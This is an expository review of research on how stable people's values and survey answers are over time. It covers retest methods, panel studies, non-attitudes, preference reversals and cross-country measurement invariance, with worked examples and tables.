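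Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, gave the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to 465 high-school students four times over three years, from age 15 to 18. Overall profile stability averaged .66, but part of that came from an ordering of values that the students shared with their classmates. Distinctive stability, which corrects for this shared ordering, was much lower, averaging .45.

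### Separating random error from real change

A test-retest correlation of .60 may mean that people's values changed, or only that their answers contain random error. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with two surveys, but they can with three, because real change accumulates over time, while random error lowers the correlation by the same proportion whether the interval is one year or ten.

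In 1969 the sociologist David Heise turned this difference into a method. Let ρ (rho) be the reliability of the score, which he assumed to be the same in every survey. Let s12 be the true stability between surveys 1 and 2, meaning the correlation that a researcher would find if the scores contained no error. Then

r12 = ρ · s12

r23 = ρ · s23

r13 = ρ · s12 · s23

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

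ρ = (r12 · r23) / r13

Suppose each survey correlates at .60 with the next, and the first correlates at .50 with the third. The reliability is (.60 × .60)/.50, or .72, and the true stability over one interval is .50/.60, or .83. The first and third surveys would have correlated at .60 if error alone had moved people's answers, and at .36 if real change alone had.

If people change at a constant rate, correlations over two intervals of different lengths are enough to separate random error from real change. On the psychology blog Replication Index, *Personality over time* (2021) gives the example of religious values, with a correlation of .75 after one year and .60 after twenty. If ρ is the reliability of the measure and s is the yearly stability of the values, then .75 = ρs and .60 = ρs²⁰, which gives a reliability of about .76 and a yearly stability of about .99. The true stability over twenty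 years is .79, so two decades of change lower the observed correlation almost as much as random error does.

Heise's method also assumes that errors on different occasions are unrelated, and that people's values at the first survey affect their values at the third only through their values at the second. The second assumption fails if people's values change and then return to their earlier levels. Bardi and colleagues cite a comparison of Finnish adolescents and students in which security became more important after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then returned to its earlier level. If individuals' values change this way, the first and third surveys will agree more closely than the method's equations imply, and the method will count a real but temporary change as error.

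### Retests after a few weeks

A simpler way to estimate reliability is to repeat the questionnaire so soon that few people can have changed. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) did this in *Sixteen going on sixty six*, a study of personality traits over 50 years, with a separate group of 38 people who answered twice within a short time.

The usual source for the stability of answers to value surveys is a 2005 review by Schwartz. Bardi and colleagues cite it for correlations of around .90 over a month and .60 over two years, in samples with no particular life changes. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites it for an average correlation of .75 over six weeks. Two extra weeks of real change can't explain a fall from .90 to .75, so the figures probably come from different samples or questionnaires. Both figures may overestimate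 reliability, because respondents can remember their earlier answers and a worry that lasts a month will affect their answers both times.

Value scores are more repeatable than Cronbach's alpha suggests. Among the adolescents Bardi and colleagues surveyed, tradition had the lowest alpha of the ten values (.47) and achievement the highest (.79), yet over nine months the tradition scores correlated at .66 and the achievement scores at .61. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to the different questions about a value correlate, whereas a retest compares people's totals with their own earlier totals. Even unrelated questions will therefore produce a high retest correlation as long as people's answers to each one persist.

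We would expect this if the tradition score adds up several separate convictions, each fairly stable. A high retest correlation is therefore poor evidence for the reflective model. Someone who drinks the same amounts of beer and wine every week also has a stable total, even if the two habits are unconnected.

### Retests after months and years

Most of the evidence comes from longer intervals. Bardi and colleagues ran four studies. In one, Australian adults repeatedly chose the most and least important values from sets of six. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016), Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed young adults three times over eight years.

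The longest series are German. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two panels, surveys that return to the same people. One began with young people in the peace movement, who rated ten values such as politeness and social power. The other is a household survey of the general population, whose respondents rated life goals such as career success and having children. The team combined each panel's answers into scores for Schwartz's four higher-order groups of values.

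| Study | People | Questionnaire | Interval | Test-retest correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bardi and colleagues | 119 British students, average age 20 | Schwartz Value Survey | 3 months | .48 to .76 |
| Bardi and colleagues | 811 pupils at seven German schools and one Czech school, average age 15 | Portrait Values Questionnaire, 40 items | 9 months | .58 to .68 |
| Bardi and colleagues | 129 British students, average age 20 | Schwartz Value Survey | 1 year | .50 to .70 |
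| Bardi and colleagues | 135 Australian adults, average age 39 | Most and least important values | 2 years | .26 to .58 |
| Vecchione and colleagues (2026) | 465 students aged 15 to 18 | Portrait Values Questionnaire, 57 items | 3 years | .30 to .56 |
| Vecchione and colleagues (2016) | 270 adults, aged 20 to 28 | Portrait Values Questionnaire | 4 years, twice | Averages of .69 and .77 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, peace movement | 242 adults, from age 28 to 46 | Ratings of ten values | 3½ years, five times | .48 to .69 |
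| Smallenbroek and colleagues, general population | 7,833 adults, from about age 21 to 45 | Ratings of eight life goals | 2 to 9 years | .32 to .72 |

Within one study, the differences in stability between values are often no larger than chance would produce. With 119 students, a measured correlation of .48 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .33 to .61. The scores are also based on different numbers of questions. The 2026 study measured each of the nineteen narrow values with only three portraits, which helps explain why self-direction of action had a correlation of just .30.

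The averages of .69 and .77 among young adults are unusually high. The .77 covers four years but is as high as the six-week figure, so it may come from a statistical model that removes random error. If so, it is comparable to the .83 in the worked example, not the .60.

A larger but shorter study, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley's *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years and also found their value priorities highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

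Stability seems to rise between adolescence and adulthood. Daniel and Benish-Weisman, in *Value development during adolescence*, surveyed 520 Israeli adolescents in four successive years and found that their rank order became more stable. In the German household panel, the correlations were .35 to .55 over the two years after age 21, and .56 to .72 over the four years up to age 46. It is less clear that stability keeps rising after that. In the peace-movement panel, the correlations for conservation fell from .69 to .54 between the participants' late twenties and their forties.

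### How much of the movement lasts?

If people change at a constant rate, Schwartz's figures of .90 after a month and .60 after two years imply a true stability of about .81 per year. After ten years, the observed correlation would be about .10, and very little of the original order would remain. The German peace-movement panel is long enough to check this prediction.

Smallenbroek and colleagues report intraclass correlations of .55 to .58 for the four scores. An intraclass correlation is the share of total variation that comes from differences between people, and it roughly equals the average correlation across all fifteen pairs of surveys. The five pairs of neighbouring surveys average about .61, so the other ten pairs, which are a little over ten years apart on average, must average about .55. Tripling the interval therefore lowers the correlation by only about .06, and the correlation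 after ten years is more than five times the value expected at the constant rate.

The gap between the two sets of figures is probably too large to be explained by differences in the people and questionnaires. More likely, people's answers fluctuate around a level that changes slowly. The fluctuations would lower the correlation within the first months but reduce it little further after that. The British students' results also fit this explanation, since their correlations averaged .64 after three months and .58 after a year. Heise's equations, applied to the German panel's correlations of .61 and .55, give a reliability of about .64 and a true stability of about .95 over three and a half years. This reliability estimate counts both accidental mistakes in answering and any concern that had passed by the next survey as error.

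Panel studies often report how much of the variation in answers comes from change within persons, but that share includes random error. Smallenbroek and colleagues put it at around 45 per cent in the peace-movement panel and conclude that values are not stable in adulthood. If reliability is .64, 36 of those percentage points are error or short-lived fluctuation, and lasting change accounts for less than 10.

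Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied a Dutch panel of 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70, who answered a version of Rokeach's survey between 2008 and 2019. They found intraclass correlations from .45 for hedonism to .59 for conformity, and infer that hedonism changes most within individuals. However, they measured hedonism with one item, "a comfortable life", and conformity with three, so hedonism scores would contain more error even if the value were just as stable. Steady individual trends explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variance in each score.

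Some of the change in people's answers is real, because life events predict it. The Australian adults in the study by Bardi and colleagues marked which of 33 events, from the death of a spouse to a change of school, had happened to them in the two years between surveys. People who had been through more upheaval changed their values more (r = .25). Among those with less upheaval, the retest correlations ran from .36 to .68, compared with .26 to .58 for the whole sample. Age mattered less than events. Upheaval didn't push values in one direction, and the team suggests that the same shock may make one person more devout and lead another to abandon religion.

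### Changes in the average

Average scores change slowly. Between the ages of 28 and 46, people in the German peace-movement panel had average scores that rose by about half a point on a nine-point scale for conservation and about a fifth of a point for self-transcendence, and fell by a fifth of a point for self-enhancement. Openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered. In the general population, conservation and self-transcendence also rose, while self-enhancement and openness fell.

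The agreement on conservation is weaker than it looks, because the household survey measured conservation by how important people rated a happy partnership and having children. A rise between the ages of 21 and 45 may only show that people care more about family life once they have a family. The peace-movement panel measured it with questions about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, which are closer to what Schwartz means by conservation.

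Surveys that compare age groups on a single occasion can be misleading about how individuals change. In New Zealand, older people rated conservation and self-transcendence higher than younger people did. Yet individuals' ratings of both fell over the three years of the study, according to Smallenbroek and Stanciu's account of it. The older people may have grown up with different values, or something in those three years may have lowered everyone's ratings.

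Analyses of a single panel can find different trends. Leijen and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used the same Dutch panel as Smallenbroek and Stanciu, but included only the 1,599 people who had answered every time up to 2020. They found no change within individuals in achievement or hedonism. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who used a larger sample and different scales, found that achievement fell by .015 standard deviations a year and hedonism rose by .008, each less than a fifth of a standard deviation over the whole period. Their fastest average change was a rise in universalism of .021 a year. Changes this small can easily appear or disappear depending on the choice of respondents and questions.

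### Are values as stable as personality traits?

Psychologists have studied the stability of traits such as extraversion for much longer than the stability of values. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 3,217 test-retest correlations from 152 studies. It estimated that scores taken 6.7 years apart correlate at .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70.

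In the peace-movement panel, value scores correlated at .61 over three and a half years and .55 over about ten, which suggests that values are slightly less stable than traits at a similar age. But each score came from only two or three words, and short scales contain more error. The trait estimates also have limits. In *Personality Stability and Change*, Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) note that early reviews relied on a small number of studies, many with few participants and with measures only loosely related to current trait models. Their own analysis of rank-order stability covers 189 samples and 178,503 people.

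Comparing the stability of values and traits is fairer when both are measured in the same people. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* does this for values such as materialism and collectivism, and reports that their rank-order stability over three years was nearly as high as that of traits. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* adds ratings by informants, people who know the respondent. Over three years, informants' ratings of values were as stable as self-ratings of values and as informants' ratings of traits. This makes it less likely that value scores are stable only because people repeat their own habits of answering, but doesn't rule it out, because informants have habits too and may be slow to notice that a friend has changed.

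A single correlation for a whole sample can also hide differences between people. Lake and colleagues (2025), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, report that the relationship between how high a score is and how stable it is differs between values and traits. *Are Some People More Consistent?* finds that some people have more consistent trait profiles than others, and that this difference lasts over time.

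### Values change together

Schwartz's circle describes how values differ between people at one time. Bardi and colleagues asked whether it also describes how values change within a person. For each of the ten values, they subtracted each person's first score from the second, and mapped the ten differences much as Schwartz had mapped the answers. Among the adolescents in Germany and the Czech Republic, the order on the map matched the circle, except that achievement had swapped places with its neighbour power, and universalism with its neighbour benevolence. When people came to care more about one value, they also tended to care slightly more about its neighbours and less about the values opposite it.

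The pattern has many exceptions. The two dimensions of each map accounted for only 33 to 36 per cent of the variation in the differences. Over their first three months at university, British students who came to care more about stimulation tended to become less concerned with hedonism (r = −.26), although the two values are neighbours on the circle.

The researchers argue that their scoring doesn't produce the pattern. In three of the four studies they centred the scores, so a rise in one value has to come with a fall in at least one other. But they say centring doesn't determine which values fall. It makes all the changes slightly negatively related to one another, and neither that nor independent random errors would place conformity next to security and opposite self-direction.

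A passing state of mind, however, could produce changes that follow the circle. Someone who has just quarrelled with their boss may rate independence higher and obedience lower for a day, without any lasting change in their values. Bardi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out with only two surveys. Later studies with more surveys make passing states of mind less plausible as a full explanation. Vecchione and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern among young adults over eight years, and Vecchione and colleagues (2026) found it in adolescents' trends over four surveys, using all nineteen refined values.

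These results fit Schwartz's view that opposite values compete. A reflective model, in which ten separate causes produce people's answers, can fit the pattern only if the causes are allowed to change together, and it doesn't explain why they would. A network model, in which answers strengthen or weaken one another, would also produce the pattern.

### Do incoherent values change more?

If people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting values, those whose values conflict most should be the most likely to change them. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from Australia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The youngest groups were about six on average, and some of them answered by ranking pictures or choosing between short animations.

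For each sample, the team drew a map of the ten values and placed each child near the values they rated highest. A child fitted the map badly if they cared about achievement but not the neighbouring value of power, or if they gave equal weight to conformity and self-direction. The team used the size of the misfit to measure incoherence, then correlated incoherence with how much the child's values later changed. They measured change either by the largest shift in any one value or by how widely the ten shifts varied.

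Children with less coherent values changed more. Of the 88 correlations across samples and methods, 80 were positive and significant. Pooled over the samples, the correlations were .29 to .40 when the researchers compared children with the map of their own sample, and .15 to .20 with Schwartz's theoretical circle. Age made almost no difference.

The researchers suggest that inner conflict leads young people to revise their values, or that they gradually adopt the more coherent values of those around them. But the same correlation would appear if some children ticked boxes at random or had no settled values to report. Their profiles would be incoherent in the first survey, and their values would seem to change a great deal by the second.

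The results give some support to this explanation. The pooled correlations were .20 to .40 when the team measured change as the difference between the first two surveys, and .15 to .29 when they used the trend over three or more, which a single careless answer affects less. The two ranges aren't fully comparable, because only nine of the samples had three or more surveys. Carelessness in the first survey may not fully explain the correlation, since some correlation remains in the longer series, but the trend also includes the first survey and so could still reflect that carelessness. A stronger test would measure incoherence in the first survey and estimate change only from later ones.

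### Naming a life context

Value questionnaires usually don't specify a setting, because Schwartz holds that a person has the same priorities at work, at school and at home. *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire* (2019) reports a test of this assumption with sociology students, 52 in Austria and 61 in South Africa. The students completed the ordinary questionnaire, then completed it again with their family and home in mind, and two weeks later with the university in mind.

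The students seemed to draw on one set of values throughout, but how they ranked them depended somewhat on the setting. The design makes it hard to tell how much the setting mattered. Nobody repeated the ordinary questionnaire after two weeks, so the difference between the ordinary and the university answers includes whatever would have changed anyway. The comparison with the family version may instead understate the setting's effect, because students filled it in straight after the ordinary one and may have remembered their answers and stayed close to them.

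Even a modest effect of setting would matter for the retest studies. Someone who thinks of their children in one survey and their office in the next may give different answers without having changed or made a mistake. Heise's method would count that difference as random error, but researchers could reduce the difference by naming the setting in the question.

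## When an answer changes, was there a settled value behind it?

Suppose a woman agrees in one survey that the government should leave housing to private business, and disagrees two years later. She may have changed her mind, read a vague question differently, thought of another side of the issue, or had no opinion either time. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these is most common. Most of their evidence comes from questions about public policy and choices between gambles, so not all of it applies to values.

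### Firm opinions and coin tosses

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a panel of Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% took the same side in two successive surveys, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their party loyalties were far more stable. Converse inferred from roll-call votes that 90% of members of Congress would have kept to the same side, but he had no repeated interviews with them.

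People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If they had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. Converse argued that only one plausible model fits this pattern: a hard core of people have perfectly stable opinions, and everyone else answers at random. Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion on the question a non-attitude.

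Converse tested the model on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, a question he chose because it was abstract and little had happened in those years to shake a firm view. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must be answering at random, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should be unrelated. The actual correlation was .004. Those who didn't switch are a mixture of people with a real opinion and people who happened to guess the same way twice. For them the model predicted a correlation of .47, and the actual figure was .49. Converse estimated that under 20 per cent of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds.

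He also considered the objection that the questions were bad. People who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on it, approaching the stability of party loyalty. The same question could evidently be reliable for one person and unreliable for another.

### Stable opinions and vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to the questions. In his model, people have stable opinions, but their answers scatter around those opinions because the wording and answer categories are vague. When he applied the model to Converse's data, vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. He also estimated how much each respondent's answers scattered and found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, whereas Converse's model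 implies large differences.

Heise's method for separating error from change leads to a similar conclusion. If the correlations between each pair of the three surveys are equal, his equations put the true stability at 1 and count all the inconsistency as error. The private-enterprise question had a correlation of .24 between the first two surveys, which would then be its reliability. So perfectly stable opinions would produce the same pattern that persuaded Converse that most people had no opinion, if the question measured them very badly.

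Converse's and Achen's models are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same correlation between two surveys. Take a yes/no question with an even split. If 40 per cent of people never change their answer and the rest toss a coin, as in Converse's model, the correlation is .40, because only the fixed 40 per cent contribute to it. If everyone has a favoured answer and gives it with probability .816, as in Achen's model, the correlation is (2 × .816 − 1)², which is also .40.

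| Pattern of answers | 40% fixed, 60% random | Everyone gives their favoured answer with probability .816 |
|---|---|---|
| Alike in two surveys | 70% | 70% |
| Alike in three surveys | 55% | 55% |
| Alike in four surveys | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Three of one answer and one of the other | 30% | 42% |
| Two of each answer | 22.5% | 13.5% |

A third survey doesn't help separate these two populations. With three yes/no answers, either all three pairs match or exactly one does. If 70 per cent of pairs match, people have 2.1 matching pairs on average, so 55 per cent of them must have three and 45 per cent must have one. Converse's test can't separate the populations either, because in both, people who switch between the first two surveys show a correlation of zero between the second and third, and people who don't switch show one of .57. Real questions seldom split evenly, and Converse's had five answer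 categories, so in practice the two populations' results would be less alike. Still, his result is much weaker evidence for coin-tossing than it looks.

A fourth survey produces different results in the two populations, but with 1,000 respondents the gap between 47.5 and 44.5 per cent is only about twice the standard error. The mixed patterns are more useful for telling the populations apart. Coin-tossers often give each answer twice, whereas people with a leaning more often depart from it once.

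In 2008, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder reduced random error by averaging people's answers to several questions on the same broad issue. They concluded that stable opinions on such issues are widespread. If Achen's respondents answered ten such questions and leaned the same way on all of them, averaging their answers would raise the correlation between surveys from .40 to .40/(.40 + .60/10), or .87.

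But the same calculation holds for Converse's population, provided the same 40 per cent have fixed opinions on all ten questions and each person's opinions all lean the same way. A high correlation between averages shows that the answers share something stable, but not that everyone has it. The spread of the averages would be more informative, because people who answer at random would mostly say yes to about five questions in ten, while people with a leaning would say yes to about eight or about two. Even if everyone has a leaning, they may not have an opinion on each policy.

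### Drawing on mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject both accounts. They complain that "measurement error", which often makes up half or more of the variance in answers, is little more than a name for unexplained variation. In their theory, most people have reasons to favour each side of an issue, called considerations. A question brings some of these to mind, more often those the person has thought about recently, and the person answers by averaging them.

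Suppose four-fifths of someone's considerations favour more public spending. If one comes to mind at random, they will support more spending 80 per cent of the time. If three come to mind and the majority decides, that rises to about 90 per cent. People who follow politics should therefore give steadier answers, because more considerations come to mind for them. Early research did not find this, but later studies that tested people's political knowledge did. Those later results count against Achen's finding that people hardly differ in how much their answers vary.

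In panel data, a person who draws one consideration from an 80–20 mixture looks almost the same as one of Achen's respondents with a .816 chance of giving their favoured answer. Achen thinks the person has one opinion that the question measures badly, while Zaller and Feldman think the person has several reasons but hasn't combined them into an opinion. More surveys of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, so Zaller and Feldman asked people what they were thinking.

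In 1987 interviewers questioned 457 Americans in May, and 360 of them again in June, about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Some respondents answered each question and then explained their thoughts, while others said what came to mind first and then answered. Depending on the question, 36 to 48 per cent of those who explained afterwards showed some sign of conflict or ambivalence, compared with about 75 per cent of those who gave their thoughts first. In May, one teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and expressed no conflict in either interview.

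People whose remarks all pointed one way were also more likely to repeat their answer. On aid to Black Americans, when people explained their answers afterwards, 96 per cent of those with one-sided remarks repeated their answer, against 57 per cent of those whose remarks were evenly divided. This comparison is partly circular, because someone who answers at random each month and then defends the answer will make opposing remarks whenever the answer changes. Remarks made before answering are better evidence, and for those the figures were 88 and 57 per cent. But the evenly divided groups had only 7 and 14 people, respectively.

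Experiments that vary the order of questions give stronger support. In one from the Cold War, 37 per cent of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. The share rose to 73 per cent when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Zaller and Feldman cite other experiments in which earlier questions moved answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and called it very important. Other respondents were not susceptible. People who call an issue very important probably have views on it, so non-attitudes are a poor explanation for their shifting answers.

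### Preferences that depend on how one asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people can contradict themselves in a predictable way. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they had 261 male undergraduates choose between paired bets and later put a price on each bet separately. In each pair, one bet had a high chance of winning and the other was a long shot with a larger prize. Students who chose the safer bet often put the higher price on the long shot, a pattern known as a preference reversal.

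Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same thing among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino. One pair of bets looked like this, with each chip worth 25 cents:

| Bet | Chance to win | Chance to lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

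Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, reports that the gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But about 88 per cent of them asked a higher selling price for the long shot, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet. Someone's choice therefore barely predicted which bet they would price higher. Purely random errors wouldn't push nearly everyone's prices in the same direction.

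Preferences can also reverse when a person answers each kind of question consistently. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who chose the safer of two bets all three times they offered the pair. He bid 400 points for it each time, but bid 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one. Retesting only his choices would suggest a settled preference for the safer bet, even though his bids consistently favored the other. Repeating one kind of question can't reveal such a reversal, whether the people answering are gamblers or AI annotators.

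Slovic traces the reversals to how people set prices. They seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough, which makes the long shot look valuable. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. In a 1990 experiment, Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash, and looked at cases where the cash lay between the two prices a person had set. Someone who preferred the cash to a long shot they had priced higher had overpriced the long shot, judged by their own choices. This overpricing accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals, and only 10 per cent came from circular choices. Slovic and his colleagues added that this doesn't make the choices people's "true" preferences and the prices mistakes.

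Reversals also occur without gambles. In one problem, 67 per cent of people chose the road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of the numbers they gave implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. According to the researchers, choosing makes people give more weight to whatever matters most to them, whereas filling in a number makes them work out a trade-off.

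Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question makes prominent. He applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. The experiments don't test whether people construct everyday preferences, such as tea over coffee, anew each morning, and it would be hard to show that they do.

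### Can people discover what they prefer?

Economists had good reason to resist these results, because their theories assume that people have consistent preferences. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments, including that the experimenters were psychologists. In 1979 they ran their own version to discredit the findings, but the reversals remained. Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether in 1994, eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

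Plott replied to the psychologists with the discovered preference hypothesis, which he set out in 1996 in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. According to the hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but don't always act on them in unfamiliar situations. With enough practice and incentive, they come to choose what they wanted all along. A decade earlier, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott had accepted that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but defended keeping it because no alternative did as much.

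The results of the market experiments match the hypothesis's prediction, and they show that a reversal in a single session needn't be permanent. However, people can also learn to be consistent under heavy penalties when they had no prior preference to discover. A better test would train one group through choices and another through prices. If both groups ended up preferring the same bets, that would suggest they shared something before the training. If each group kept the preference its own method encouraged, it would be misleading to say that people had discovered their preferences.

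The hypothesis is also of little use where people get no feedback. A trader finds out quickly that a price was too high, but someone who tells an interviewer how much a clean river is worth to them, or rates the importance of tradition, gets no such feedback.

### Do changed answers stay changed?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, asked whether people who change an answer keep to the new one. They compared two models. In active updating, a change becomes the new starting point for later answers. In settled dispositions, people drift from a baseline for a while and then return to it. With three surveys, their equation is

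expected answer 3 = α + β[φ × answer 2 + (1 − φ) × answer 1]

where α (alpha) is a constant and β (beta) measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. If people return to a baseline, the first two answers are equally good guides and φ (phi) is .5. If changes last, the second answer is the better guide and φ moves towards 1.

They applied this to 183 questions from the American General Social Survey, which interviewed people three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions, and most values of φ were between .5 and .6. So for a large part of a modern survey, an answer from four years ago predicts the current one roughly as well as an answer from two years ago, as Converse found.

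One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have repeated their new answer in the third survey. But 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 as evidence of lasting change. Their count is slightly too low, because everyone who changed for good would repeat the new answer, leaving fewer people to repeat it by chance. If 37 people changed for good and half of the other 220 repeated their new answer by chance, the total is 147. Those 37 people are still less than 2 per cent of the sample.

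There was more lasting change on some topics, including gay rights, on which political leaders were changing position at the time, and matters with some outside support, such as party membership and church attendance. The highest φ was for confidence in the executive branch of government, in the panel where the president changed between the first two surveys. People had probably kept the same standards and applied them to the new president. On 22 questions, updating differed by age, mostly because people aged 30 and under updated more.

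A "settled disposition" in this sense needn't be a firm opinion. Someone who answers every survey by tossing a coin also returns to a baseline, halfway between yes and no. Kiley and Vaisey recognize this, and say their model is consistent with theories in which people make up answers on the spot. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* separates durable opinions from temporary answers that people build out of stored considerations, using 544 questions from ten panels.

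Later analysts applied a different statistical model to more than 500 questions from the same survey and found even stronger evidence that people form their dispositions before adulthood. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) counters that short panels miss the lasting changes that follow major transitions in people's lives, and uses six long-running panels to account for both these changes and early influences. The two positions may be closer than they seem, because rare changes add up. If 1.6 per cent of people changed their view for good every two years, as on the abortion question, and everyone was equally likely to be among them, more than a quarter would have changed at least once in 40 years.

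### Policy answers and values

People with stable values can still give unstable answers about policy. Zaller and Feldman describe Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about whether the government should guarantee incomes. He wanted more equality and thought most rich people were undeserving, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. He couldn't decide how much weight to give each concern. If an interviewer had made him say yes or no every year, his answers might well have varied while both convictions stayed the same. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* similarly argues that citizens have meaningful values and beliefs, but that these are too incomplete and incoherent to yield definite preferences about policy.

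Converse's and Achen's models were both built for policy questions, and neither shows how many people lack a value such as security or benevolence. Value scores correlate more strongly over time, at around .60 over two years in Schwartz's review, but each score averages several answers. If a score with that correlation came from two equally good questions about the same value, answers to each question alone would correlate at only about .43. This is well above the .24 for private enterprise, but still low enough that any of the explanations of unstable answers could apply.

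The preference reversals concern money, risk and public programmes. They are relevant to the relative importance of values, which centred scores are meant to capture, but they don't show that people invent their values. In the road-safety problem, people presumably cared about both lives and costs under either method, but the method affected how much each counted. People might also rate two values as equally important in a questionnaire yet consistently favour one when they have to choose, though none of these experiments tested that.

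One of the closest questions to Schwartz's values among Kiley and Vaisey's 183 is whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves, which resembles the opposition between conformity and self-direction. Answers to it showed some lasting change, although the topic was not especially prominent in those years. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may change people's minds about it.

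## Do value surveys measure the same thing in different countries?

Researchers often use value surveys to rank countries, for instance by how much their people care about tradition. In doing so, they assume that two people who care equally about tradition will give the same answers wherever they live. If one country's translators chose a stronger word, or its people are more willing to say that the person described in a question is like them, the averages will differ even if the values don't. Measurement invariance rules this out, because it requires answers to relate to the value in the same way in every country. Schwartz's questionnaires often meet this condition well enough to compare how values relate to other things, but seldom well enough to compare averages.

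### Three levels of invariance

To compare countries, the reflective equation needs one more term, an intercept τ (tau):

x_j = τ_j + λ_jη + ε_j

The latent variable η, the loading λ_j and the error ε_j are as before. The intercept is the average answer among people whose η is zero, and researchers can set zero wherever is convenient, such as at one country's mean. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) describes a hierarchy of levels, each requiring more of this equation to be the same in every country than the one before.

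| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which value | Neither averages nor relationships |
| Metric | The loadings λ as well | How the value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts τ as well | The average importance of the value |

Suppose that in each of two countries, religious people score half a unit higher on tradition than other people do. If a question's loading is 0.8 in the first country and 0.4 in the second, religious people's answers will be 0.4 points higher in the first and 0.2 points higher in the second. Religion would seem to matter twice as much in the first country. Equal loadings prevent this mistake for covariances and regression slopes, but correlations also depend on how much people differ within each country.

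Now suppose that the loadings are equal and the two countries have the same true mean on tradition, which we can set to zero, but the intercept is 3.0 in one country and 3.4 in the other. The average answers are then 3.0 and 3.4, and the gap of 0.4 comes entirely from the intercepts. That is a large gap for a value survey. When Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) scored 49 cultural groups on the nineteen refined values, the middle half of the groups typically spanned only about a third of a point.

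All of this assumes that a value causes the answers, and some researchers argue that a nation's score doesn't need invariance.

### Where the bias comes from

Sometimes the concept itself differs between cultures. More often, perhaps, people in different countries understand a single question differently. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a 2013 survey on national identity that asked how proud people were of their country's social security system. The survey researcher Katharina Meitinger asked people in five countries what the question brought to mind. Many Mexicans thought it was about public safety and mentioned violence, without realizing they had misunderstood. Americans mostly thought of retirement benefits, and Spaniards of health care. The set of questions passed the metric test but failed the scalar one.

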